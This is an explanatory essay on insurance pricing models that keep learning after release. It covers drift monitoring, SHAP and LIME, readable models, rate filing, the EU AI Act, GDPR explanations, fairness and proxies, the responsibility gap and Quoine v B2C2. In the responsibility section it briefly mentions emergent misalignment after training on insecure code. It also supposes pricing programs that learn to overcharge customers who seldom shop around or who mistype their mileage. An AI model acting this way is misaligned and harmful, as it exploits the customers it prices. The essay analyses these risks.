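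A frozen model can become wrong because the market changes. Brauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. In virtual drift, the mix of customers changes, as when there is an influx of young drivers. In real concept drift, the same kind of customer starts to cost more or less, as when repair costs rise.

Many insurers mainly look for changes in their mix of customers. The Burning Cost blog post *Does PSI Model Monitoring Actually Catch Pricing Model Drift* (2026) describes the Population Stability Index as the check that most British pricing teams run. The index compares customers' current features with those in the training data, and teams review a model if it exceeds 0.25 for an important feature. Because the index only tracks customers' features, it can stay at zero while repair costs double.

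Insurers can detect such a rise from claims, but only slowly. They divide actual claims by expected claims, so a ratio of 1.10 means that claims cost 10% more than the model predicted. According to Burning Cost's *Your Pricing Model Is Drifting* (2026), insurers usually investigate when the ratio falls outside 0.90 to 1.10, and act when it stays outside 0.85 to 1.15 for two quarters in a row. But claims take 12 to 18 months to develop fully, so an insurer that starts undercharging in March may lack reliable evidence until the following year.

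Sales data arrive much sooner. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Model validation and monitoring personal lines pricing handout* tracks a model of telephone sales month by month from March 2008 to February 2009, after fitting it to the first three months. It suggests resampling the data many times to see how much the accuracy measure varies by chance, then using that variation to set the thresholds for a closer review.

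Prices themselves are available immediately, so a daily table of average quotes by age and claims record could have shown the March rise within days, before any customer had time to complain. The difficulty is false alarms. If an insurer watches 40 groups of drivers and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by luck in a given month, an average of two groups a month will do so.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a drift alarm should lead to retraining, since the apparent drift may come from corrupted data. If somebody has mixed up two columns, for example, retraining fits the model to the mistake. The paper proposes a choice between continuing, retraining, alerting a person and rolling back to an earlier version. Retraining has to pass three tests, and if there are signs of drift but a test fails, the current model stays in use while a person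 investigates.

Brauer and colleagues offer a way to avoid some refits. They check whether the model still ranks customers correctly by risk, and whether the customers at each predicted cost still cost that much on average. If all claims rise by 10%, the ranking stays correct but the predictions are too low. The insurer can then raise all the predictions without refitting every factor, so the prediction for the 45-year-old beginner doesn't jump for an unrelated reason.

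A learning program needs a stricter rule because it can keep changing while people investigate. An insurer might have the program stop learning and revert to the last approved version if the average quote for any group of 1,000 or more drivers changes by over 3% in a week. This limits how long unexpected pricing can last, but it doesn't cancel policies already sold, and the approved version may be out of date by then. The rule will also sometimes stop a program that has correctly responded to a change in the market.

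### What SHAP and LIME compute

SHAP and LIME are two popular methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Suppose a model sets these four prices, and a quarter of all drivers fall into each group:

| Driver | Country | City |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or over | $400 | $460 |
| Under 25 | $440 | $700 |

The average price is $500, so a young driver in the city pays $200 more than average. SHAP divides this $200 between her age and her area. Young drivers pay $570 on average, so if the calculation starts with her age, age adds $70 and the city another $130. City drivers pay $580 on average, so if it starts with her area, the city adds $80 and age another $120. SHAP averages the results of both orders and attributes $95 to her age and $105 to the city.

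To explain the price a model gives a customer, LIME creates many altered copies of the customer's data, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the resulting prices, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They describe the model's behaviour only for similar customers and may be wrong for someone quite different.

Even for a frozen model, these explanations can be poor predictions. The young driver might expect to save $105 by moving to the country, but her premium would fall by $260. The $105 estimate is too low because SHAP splits the extra charge for being both young and in the city between the two factors. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) shows that standard SHAP values recover a model's effects exactly if the model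 only adds up one effect per factor, but can mislead when factors interact. For one customer in the paper, XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, had interactions of up to eight factors.

After an update, an old explanation may no longer apply. In the earlier renewal example, SHAP might have attributed the program's choice of $520 to the driver's age and clean record. One good renewal then changed the program's preferred premium to $500 for drivers with the same age and record. SHAP and LIME don't compute how close the two estimates were or how the next customer would respond.

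### Models that people can read

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation of a black box will sometimes be wrong unless it always matches the model, in which case it would amount to a readable model itself. An actuary who can read the model can look up the premium for a $100,000 car before anyone asks to insure one. If the insurer refits the model after every sale, she has to read it again each time.

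Krúpová and colleagues tested the explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that can still capture irregular patterns. It builds a separate curve for each factor, such as the driver's age, from many small decision trees, then adds the curves together. A second version also includes selected pairs of factors, which people can inspect as coloured grids. As in the usual GLM, each effect multiplies the expected cost.

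The researchers compared ten models that predicted the cost of accidental damage claims, using French car insurance data from 2012 to 2021. The data came from the actuarial firm Addactis, where two of the researchers work. Predicting the average cost for every claim gave an error of 0.8029 on the test data, by a standard measure on which lower is better.

| Model | Error on test data |
|---|---|
| GLM | 0.7364 |
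| Explainable boosting machine | 0.7356 |
| Explainable boosting machine with pairs | 0.7318 |
| XGBoost | 0.7332 |

The readable boosting machine with pairs did slightly better than XGBoost, and the GLM achieved about 94% of the best model's improvement over the plain average. The GLM had an advantage because the researchers used the boosting machine's curves to choose the GLM's factors and groups. In one statistical test, no model was significantly more accurate than the GLM, but in another, both XGBoost and the boosting machine with pairs were.

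A readable model is not necessarily accurate. A neural network that also adds up one curve per factor had the worst error of the ten, at 0.7447. Adding pairs of factors also makes a model harder to read, because it can change the apparent effect of each factor on its own.

Results from other data vary. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) compares pricing models on several countries' records. On the Norwegian data, only the plain neural network tested as significantly less accurate than other models. In the master's thesis *Beyond Generalized Linear Models*, Reil (2024) found that machine learning predicted both the frequency and the cost of a Dutch insurer's car claims better than GLMs did. Reil also applied SHAP and LIME, but interviews with people in the industry indicated that explaining the models to regulators would still be difficult. Reil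 recommends using machine learning alongside GLMs instead of replacing them.

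## What the law asks of a premium set by a learning system

Suppose a motor insurer's program changes its rating factors every Monday, using credit scores, telematics (recordings of how people drive) and the quotes that customers accepted or refused the week before. Whether the insurer may use this program depends largely on where it sells its policies. Most American states require insurers to file new rates, and in some the regulator has to approve them first. The EU lets motor insurers set premiums without approval, but they have to keep records, be able to explain their prices and avoid discrimination. In Britain, an insurer may not charge a renewing customer more than it would charge her as a new one.

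### Rates that an insurer must file first

American states do most of the country's insurance regulation, and their laws generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A rate is inadequate if it is too low to cover expected claims and expenses, and unfairly discriminatory if it differs between customers in a way that their expected costs do not justify. The insurer submits a rate filing so that the regulator can check its rates. The filing contains the base rates, the rating factors, the formula that combines them and the supporting data.

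States differ in when an insurer may start charging a new rate. In a prior-approval state, it has to wait for the regulator's consent. In a file-and-use state, it can start once it has filed the rate, sometimes after a short waiting period. In a use-and-file state, it can start immediately and file shortly afterwards.

Suppose the filed base rate is $500 and the factor for drivers in their fifties with clean records is 1.10, which gives a premium of $550. One Monday the program raises the factor to 1.188, which increases the premium by 8% to $594. In a prior-approval or file-and-use state, the insurer breaks the law with its first sale at that price because it hasn't filed the new factor, even if that factor predicts claims better than the old one. In a use-and-file state, the insurer may sell at $594 before filing, but it has to file each Monday's new version, up to 52 times a year.

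A price that keeps changing does not in itself break these rules. In telematics insurance, a driver's premium can change every month because her driving changes, but the formula stays as filed, so the regulator can enter any driving record into it and calculate the price. The weekly program differs because it changes the formula itself.

An insurer could file the learning rule itself and argue that the regulator has therefore seen the basis for every later price. But those prices also depend on how customers respond after the filing, so the regulator couldn't calculate them or tell whether they would be excessive. A minimum and maximum for each factor would let the regulator at least judge the extremes. Two identical drivers who bought on different Mondays would still pay different prices, and the insurer would have no cost-based reason for the difference if the update used only accepted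 and refused quotes.

For the same reason, filing the 1.188 might not make it lawful. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators develop common standards, published a *Price Optimization White Paper* in 2015. It recommended that states treat price differences based on an individual customer's willingness to pay or tendency to shop around as unfairly discriminatory. The program learned from customers' responses, so the extra $44 could be such a difference.

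California has one of the strictest filing systems. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, motor insurers need the insurance commissioner's approval before they use a new rate. An application normally counts as approved after 60 days if nobody has called for a hearing. If the insurer wants to raise its rates by more than 7% overall and a consumer asks for a hearing in time, the commissioner must hold one. If each application took the full 60 days, an insurer that applied every week would have eight or nine pending at once, and each set of rates would be about two months old before any customer paid it.

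Proposition 103 also requires the driver's safety record to matter most in a motor premium, followed by annual mileage and then years of driving experience. A weekly update could change this order without anyone intending it. More rules may follow, as the state's insurance department is surveying the public about AI and has called a workshop for December 15, 2026, to inform future regulation, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards* (2026).

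### Examinations between filings

State regulators can also examine how an insurer manages its models. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin is meant to guide insurers in applying existing law to AI and is neither a model law nor a regulation, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* explains. About half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

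The NAIC has since drafted an AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of optional questions for examiners to ask insurers. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026, and a working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's November 14–17 meeting. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the most notable change, which is that regulators may now leave GLMs, rule-based systems and fixed formulas out of the inquiry, on the ground that rate filings already provide enough oversight of them.

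According to Legal 500, insurers had suggested judging a model by whether it stays fixed and is easy to inspect, whatever it is called. The weekly program would fail that test even if it were an ordinary GLM, because the insurer refits it between filings. The draft also has examiners ask which material changes lead an insurer to reapprove or revalidate a model. Speaking to regulators in August, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best recommended deciding on such triggers in advance. According to the NAIC (2026) minutes, he also said that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence of control if it never leads to any changes.

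Colorado has gone further than guidance. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) has applied since October 15, 2025 to private motor insurers that use external consumer data or models built on it. External data includes credit scores and telematics. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that naming telematics brings usage-based insurance under the rules.

An insurer covered by the regulation must keep an up-to-date inventory of its models with version control, and record an explanation and a reason for every material change. It has to monitor the models for drift and document whatever tests for unfair discrimination the Division prescribes. The board of directors or one of its committees oversees all this. The first annual compliance report from motor insurers was due on July 1, 2026. It may run to ten pages at most, and an officer of the company has to sign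 it. If the insurer can't attest that it complies, it has to submit a plan for putting things right. (The regulation rests on a 2021 insurance statute. Colorado's general law on automated decisions is separate and takes effect on January 1, 2027, although a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement, as reported in the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).)

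The weekly program would add up to 52 versions a year to the inventory. The regulation does not define a material change, which leaves a gap for gradual learning. If the program raises a factor by 0.3% a week, no single update looks material, but after 26 weeks the factor is 8% higher. To detect this gradual increase, an insurer has to compare each version with the last one it explained rather than with the previous week's.

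### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

EU countries cannot copy the American system because Solvency II, the main EU directive on insurance supervision, forbids them to require prior approval of ordinary motor premiums. The AI Act instead regulates some insurance pricing systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in motor or home insurance. The high-risk duties therefore do not apply to the weekly program unless the insurer also uses it to price, for example, health cover.

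Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but doesn't have to, so models that no longer learn count too. But two of the high-risk rules deal specifically with systems that continue to learn.

Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs distort the data it later learns from. The Act calls these distortions feedback loops. Suppose a health insurer has 100 customers in one occupation. Eighty cost it $400 a year each and 20 cost $1,400, which makes an average of $600. The program wrongly charges them all $750, and half of the cheaper customers leave. The average cost of those who stay is

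(40 × 400 + 20 × 1,400) / 60 ≈ $733

The new records appear to support a price that was far too high when the program first set it. An actuary who compares only this year's premiums with this year's claims would find almost nothing wrong.

The other rule concerns the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes into use. In insurance pricing the provider, usually the company that developed the system, does this check itself. Any later substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, because continual learning would be practically impossible if every weekly update counted as a substantial modification.

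A health insurer might state in the description that the program refits 30 named factors every Monday, that no premium may move more than 3% from the assessed version, and that the insurer goes back to that version if the error on test data rises above a stated level. An update within those limits would need no new assessment, but adding data from customers' fitness trackers would probably require one. A provider that wrote only "the model updates weekly" would have described the change but not its effect on performance, and could hardly rely on the exception. The rule therefore favours insurers that have already limited what their programs can learn to do.

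None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an EU amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for insurance pricing.

### Whether a GLM counts as AI

A life or health insurer that sets premiums with a GLM can have high-risk duties under the Act only if the GLM is an AI system. The Commission's guidelines on that definition exclude certain systems that do not go beyond "basic data processing", and mention linear and logistic regression in that passage. One sign of such a system is established use over many years.

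The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA’s Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) asks for confirmation that GLMs also fall outside the definition. The mathematics supports this view, since linear and logistic regression are both GLMs. It would be odd for the Act to cover a model of how many claims a customer makes but not a model of whether she claims, when both add up the same factors and differ only in the last step.

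Read literally, the exclusion in the guidelines covers systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, and a GLM that sets premiums does not do that. It is also unclear whether a familiar formula stays exempt when a program refits it every week and releases the result unchecked. A life insurer that reads the exclusion broadly avoids a lot of paperwork but risks having no assessment to show a regulator in December 2027.

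American regulators have been moving the other way on the definition. In version 5.0 of the supplement, from August 2026, the NAIC described GLMs as a machine-learning technique and warned that they too can discriminate unfairly. Version 7.0 allows an examiner to leave GLMs out but does not require it.

### Explaining a price after the model has changed

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

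An ordinary motor premium may not affect a driver significantly enough to fall under Article 22. In guidance from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of a price so high that it effectively bars someone from a service. On that reading, charging a driver in her fifties $44 more probably falls outside Article 22, while quoting $6,000 to a 19-year-old who needs a car to get to work could fall within it.

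An insurer that buys its risk scores from another company may still fall under the article. In a German case, a bank refused a loan to a person whom the credit agency SCHUFA had scored. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If an insurer lets a supplier's weekly score largely determine its quotes, the supplier may therefore be making automated decisions too.

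Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The Court interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of a poor result in an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. The explanation could consist of saying how far different personal data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

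Neither judgment deals with a model that has changed since the decision, but the word "actually" suggests that the version that set the price is the relevant one. Suppose the March version set a premium of $594 for a 52-year-old and would have set it at $500 if she had been 48. By June, updates have cut the factor for her age group from 1.188 to 1.02. If she asks about her March premium and the insurer runs the June version, it will tell her that her age added $10, when it actually added $94.

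An insurer normally has a month to answer such a request, and in that time the weekly program changes at least four times. The insurer can therefore answer correctly only if it kept the old version or recorded the explanation when it gave the quote.

It is less clear whether she may also learn why the factor for her age rose from 1.10 to 1.188. It rose because of how other customers responded to earlier quotes, not because of her own data. From the explanation the Court described, she would learn how her age affected the price, which would help her check her details for mistakes, but she would not learn that the insurer raised the price because people of her age rarely leave.

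### What EIOPA expects of motor insurers

Motor insurers outside the high-risk list still have to follow EU insurance law. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, published on 6 August 2025, tells national supervisors how to apply that law to AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk, without creating new requirements. The dispute over GLMs matters less for motor and home insurance as a result, because EIOPA says that insurers need adequate governance for mathematical models whether or not the models count as AI.

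The controls should be in proportion to the risk. An insurer first assesses how much harm a system could do, based on factors such as how many customers it affects, how far it acts on its own and whether the law makes the insurance compulsory. The weekly program scores highly on all three, including the last, because EU law requires drivers to have liability cover. A program that sorts incoming post would need far less attention.

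EIOPA expects insurers to keep records of data and methods so that a model can be reproduced and traced. In an annex meant only as illustration, EIOPA suggests that insurers record the code, training data, settings and random seeds for high-impact uses. If this is too burdensome, the insurer may find another way to keep the model auditable. For the weekly program, keeping everything on the list would mean storing up to 52 sets of training data a year. Saving each Monday's parameters would be easier, and also more reliable because retraining doesn't always reproduce a model.

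Insurers must also be able to explain the results meaningfully, and EIOPA allows several ways to do this. They can use a readable model, or keep a traditional model for pricing and use a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune it. They can also apply tools such as SHAP and LIME if they document the tools' assumptions and limits. Insurers should give supervisors and auditors a comprehensive account of how the system works, and give customers who ask a simple account of how it influenced a decision that materially affects them.

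An opaque model may be acceptable if the insurer compensates with stronger limits on the model's behaviour and more human oversight. EIOPA allows this for certain uses "where there are no suitable alternatives", and gives systems that process images, video or text as examples. A motor insurer would find it hard to argue that it has no suitable alternative, because actuaries have priced car insurance with readable models for decades. On the French claims data described earlier, a readable boosting machine was about as accurate as XGBoost.

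Responsibility stays with people whom the insurer has to name in its policies. The board answers for the overall use of AI, the compliance and audit staff check that it is lawful, and the actuaries control the systems within their field. Insurers should test high-impact uses thoroughly before and after release. Somebody has to test each new version of the weekly program between the last quote on Sunday night and the first on Monday morning. Most of the checks would therefore have to be automatic, and the staff would need the authority to keep last week's version when a check fails.

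National supervisors decide how strictly to apply all this. From August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA plans to review what they have done.

### Sex, proxies and loyal customers

Even an accurate, well-documented price can be unlawful. A 2004 EU directive required equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services but let member states allow different premiums for each sex if actuarial data justified them. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged this exception. In March 2011 the Court of Justice declared it invalid from 21 December 2012, because an exception without a time limit could delay equal treatment indefinitely. The Court did not say that the insurers' statistics were wrong. An insurer therefore can't justify charging men and women different premiums by showing that its program learned the difference from real claims.

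Proxies for sex can remain in the data after sex itself is removed. Under the Commission's guidelines on the judgment, as EIOPA summarises them, insurers should remove a proxy unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies its use and that use is appropriate and necessary. Motor insurers may still charge more for powerful engines, even though men on average drive more powerful cars, but they may not use a driver's height or weight, which also differ between men and women and have no comparable justification in motor insurance.

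The justification depends on what the program uses the factor for. Engine size can predict accidents. If the weekly program charges owners of powerful cars more because they seldom compare prices, the insurer can no longer use accident risk to justify the surcharge, even though the program is using the same customer data. The program can also combine permitted factors, such as occupation, mileage and type of car, into a good guess at a driver's sex. Reviewing each factor separately would miss that, so the insurer has to compare the prices that men and women receive, and repeat the comparison after an update.

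Such a comparison can be hard to interpret. EIOPA's annex lists several measures of fairness, including demographic parity, which requires favourable results at equal rates across groups. EIOPA warns that some group measures can conflict with the actuarial principle that customers with the same risk pay the same premium. If expected claims average $600 per customer in one group and $500 in another, an insurer that charges everyone according to risk will charge the groups different average prices. It can equalise those averages only by charging people with the same risk different amounts. EIOPA leaves the choice of measure to the insurer.

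British regulators have acted more directly on the prices loyal customers pay. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice complained to the competition authority that long-standing customers in five markets, including home insurance, were paying £4.1 billion a year too much. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then studied home and motor insurance and found that six million policyholders were paying high prices and would have saved £1.2 billion in 2018 if they had paid the average for their risk. Since January 2022, home and motor insurers have not been allowed to quote a renewing customer more than they would quote the same person as a new customer through the same sales channel.

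For the weekly program, this means comparing two prices from the same version. If last Monday's version would charge a 52-year-old $550 as a new customer, it can't charge her $594 to renew. But the rule doesn't stop the program from charging $594 to every 52-year-old with a clean record, whether new or renewing. If drivers of that age rarely shop around, the program could learn to raise both prices together, and the rule would allow the increase even though claims didn't justify it. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, partly addresses this by requiring insurers to offer fair value.

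The EU has no such detailed ban. In 2023 EIOPA issued a statement against price walking, the practice of raising premiums at successive renewals because a customer is unlikely to leave. Ireland has prohibited it in home and motor insurance since July 2022, but still lets insurers offer first-year discounts.

### Objections from insurers and replies from consumer groups

Insurers complain most about rules that duplicate one another. The NAIC is also drafting a framework for pricing models that insurers buy from other companies. According to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), commenters said that the framework repeated what states already do through rate filings, and that regulators should define "material change" objectively. The second point is fair, because a company that updates its model weekly can't sensibly ask a lawyer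 each time whether the change was material.

The Actuarial Association of Europe has a related concern about EIOPA's Opinion. It wants proportionate documentation rules, with reasonable expectations about reproducibility and long-term storage. Years of training data are expensive to store, losing them is dangerous, and the GDPR discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. This objection is weaker for the weekly program, because the insurer can save the program's parameters instead of the training data.

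Some requests would have narrowed the rules considerably. The American life insurers' association suggested that examiners ignore algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions. The regulators refused because a program can also influence a person's decision, according to the NAIC (2026) minutes. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case was similar. Insurers also wanted "adverse consumer impact" to cover only effects that break regulatory standards, since otherwise it might include lawful premium increases. The drafters didn't accept this either. It would have made the questions less useful, because an examiner often can't tell whether an increase was lawful before finding out why it happened.

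The industry did win one important change. Version 7.0 of the supplement no longer includes a question that trade groups had opposed, about whether insurers test their high-risk models for proxy relationships. When the NAIC was drafting its model bulletin in 2023, the Center for Economic Justice, an American consumer group, had argued that regulators should require insurers to test results for bias instead of mainly asking about their procedures. The insurer with the weekly program, for example, could have a committee, an inventory and a signed report for each of its 52 versions and never find out that the program charges one ethnic group more.

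Insurers often answer that they don't use protected traits. When Citizens Advice reported in 2022 that people of colour in Britain were paying about £250 a year more for car insurance on average, the Association of British Insurers replied that its members never use ethnicity to set prices. Both statements can be true, because pricing by postal area can produce such a gap without using ethnicity. The average does not show how much of the gap reflects differences in risk, and only the insurers have the claims data that could show this.

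Insurers have long argued that when prior approval is slow, prices can't keep up with costs and companies stop selling in a state. If repair costs rise by 1% a month and approval takes two months, a new rate is about 2% too low on the day it takes effect. The Consumer Federation of America, which supports California's system, estimated in 2013 that the system had saved the state's drivers more than $100 billion since voters approved it.

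The insurers' argument is somewhat persuasive for a program that updates its estimate of claims costs, though claims take so long to develop that one week of them provides very little information. It is hardly persuasive for the weekly program, which learns from accepted and refused quotes, because a two-month wait would only delay it in learning which drivers will accept a higher price.

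## Who is responsible for a decision nobody foresaw

A driver who pays 8% more because of the March rise may want to hold somebody responsible. The developers can say they wrote only the learning rule, and the managers can say they never saw the price. Both may be telling the truth. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary objects. If someone burns down her house while using a candle properly, she is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A user learns how an object will behave from its instructions, written or merely understood, and this gives her control over it. The manufacturer of a machine that keeps learning cannot give the user a fixed list of its behaviours.

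One of his examples is a lift system that uses reinforcement learning to adapt to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system changed its own parameters after installation. Even a proof that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum wouldn't rule out a half-hour wait before then.

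The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns in use can neither predict nor control its particular actions.
3. They are therefore not responsible for those actions.
4. Nobody else had the necessary knowledge and control either.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible.

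Matthias doesn't think this is acceptable. He wants morality and the law to deal with the gap, because he expects people to keep using such machines.

The law does not treat the machine itself as a candidate in step 4, though it is an obvious one. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite research showing that neither national nor international law recognises AI as a legal subject, so it can't owe anyone compensation. They also report that an expert group set up by the European Commission saw no need to change this. The group held that existing people or organisations can and should answer for the harm, so it evidently did not accept step 3.

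### Foreseeing a type of harm

A motorist who speeds past a school doesn't know whether she will hit a child, or which one. If she does hit one, she is still responsible, because she could foresee that kind of accident. Similarly, an insurer that rewards a program for profit can foresee that it may charge more to customers who seldom leave, even if nobody knows in February that those customers will be drivers in their fifties. Premise 1 is plausible only if knowing the type of harm is enough, and in that case premise 2 doesn't show that the insurer knew too little.

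Matthias's own account of learning supports this reply. He stresses that a program that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, and that its maker has to permit them. A maker who knows this has foreseen that it will make errors, though not which ones.

Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical predictions don't help to settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. But people are responsible for many risks without such a guarantee. A manufacturer that knows some of its lifts will occasionally strand people can warn its customers, or add a rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes.

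A defender of the gap can give a better answer by asking how broad the type may be. Anyone can foresee that something will go wrong with a machine, and if that were enough, makers would be responsible for everything. The type has to be narrow enough for somebody to have guarded against it. The March rise meets this standard, but the emergent misalignment that followed training on insecure code did not when researchers discovered it, since even the experts they surveyed had not expected it. The researchers therefore had a good excuse, but a developer who repeats that training today does not, because the result is now known.

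### Choosing to use the program

Premise 2 concerns control over particular actions, but people also control whether to use the machine and under what limits. The insurer chose continual learning over a frozen model. It also chose how much the program could experiment and whether to cap its price changes.

Matthias accepts part of this. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. Another of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its developers designed it to err towards false alarms rather than missed cancers, so some healthy patients will get a frightening diagnosis. If a specialist had to check every result, the program would be useless where it is most needed. Matthias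 writes that in such cases society as a whole has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks.

This answer is reasonable for a remote clinic but weak for motor insurance, where companies have for decades set prices with models that stay fixed between reviews.

A second answer is that an insurer that chooses to use a program is responsible for taking the risk, but not for the outcome. Suppose two insurers install the same program after the same tests, and only one ends up with the March rise because its customers happened to respond differently. Both insurers made the same decision. If they deserve equal blame, nobody is to blame for the additional harm the March rise caused. Philosophers disagreed about whether luck should affect blame long before learning programs existed, but we can decide who should refund the drivers without settling that question.

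According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the gap is a matter of degree, and the less people can control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Taken alone, this principle would reward carelessness. An insurer could reduce its responsibility by removing its price cap, because it would have less control over the prices. The principle makes sense only if people remain responsible for giving up control they could have kept.

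### Responsibility by role

An organisation can also decide in advance who will be responsible for a program, as EU supervisors already expect insurers to do. The responsible manager has to explain the March rise, correct it and arrange any refunds, whether or not she could have predicted it.

Matthias's defenders can object that this does not close the responsibility gap, because it still blames the manager for a price she could not have foreseen, which is the injustice he wants to avoid. They are right about blame, but Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and his argument is much weaker for liability. Someone can be liable without being at fault. For example, a parent may have to pay for a window that a child has broken.

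Assigning a role also works only if the person who holds it can act. If the manager signs a yearly report but has no authority to switch the program off, the company has chosen in advance whom to blame without giving her control.

### Quoine v B2C2

Courts have had to decide what a programmer knew about a deal that no person saw until it was done. The best-known judgment is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there using software designed mainly by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. When there were too few orders on the exchange to calculate a price, the software used one that Boonen had chosen, 10 bitcoin for one ether, although the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

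In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program stopped placing orders, and the exchange gradually ran short of them. On 19 April Quoine's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate.

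Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake about the price. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it or, in some cases, if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. Here, nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning.

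Four of the five judges therefore looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew or should have known that only somebody acting by mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He didn't need to have foreseen the particular mistake, because the legal test covers the type of mistake. Critics use the same distinction against Matthias.

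The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect his company, and that he thought such a trade unlikely. The majority accepted these findings and upheld B2C2's claim for breach of contract. They also thought the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts.

The majority drew on an English case in which several insurers used software that calculated quotes and issued policies automatically. The English court held that the insurers had to honour those policies even if they did not yet know about them. An insurer whose program underpriced a policy could therefore hardly avoid honouring it by arguing that no employee had seen the price. It would have a better case against a customer who recognised an absurdly low quote as an error and quickly accepted it.

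The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed Quoine to cancel. He proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen had in effect answered this the morning after the trades, when he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade without a final check of the terms, so a court should not add one afterwards.

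Mance's test would be easier to apply to a learning program because nobody would have to work out what a programmer foresaw years earlier. But it would only help with glaring errors, since a reasonable person who saw a premium rise by 8% would not conclude that a computer had broken down.

### What the judgment left open about learning programs

The reasoning of the Court of Appeal's majority covers deterministic programs, which the judges defined as always producing the same output from the same input. They said B2C2's software did just what Boonen had programmed it to do and could not develop its own responses. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The Court of Appeal did not decide whose knowledge would count for such a program.

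Cooper and colleagues point out that a frozen neural network is deterministic, although its training is not. Yet no programmer decided what prices the network should set. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, classes programs trained by certain machine-learning methods as non-deterministic. A court could therefore classify a frozen network as deterministic or non-deterministic, depending on whether it looked at the finished model or at its training.

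The judgment offers a starting point for learning programs, because it also takes into account what the people running a program find out before the contract is made. Suppose a pricing program learns to quote very high premiums to people who have accidentally typed an extra zero into their annual mileage. Nobody programmed it to exploit typing errors. But if the staff notice this on Tuesday and leave the program running to collect the money, they know about the mistake when a customer accepts a quote on Wednesday.

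A company might then prefer not to look. The law limits this tactic by treating people who deliberately ignore the obvious as if they knew about it. It is less clear what a court would do if the pattern was hard to find and the company never searched for it.

### Fault and strict liability

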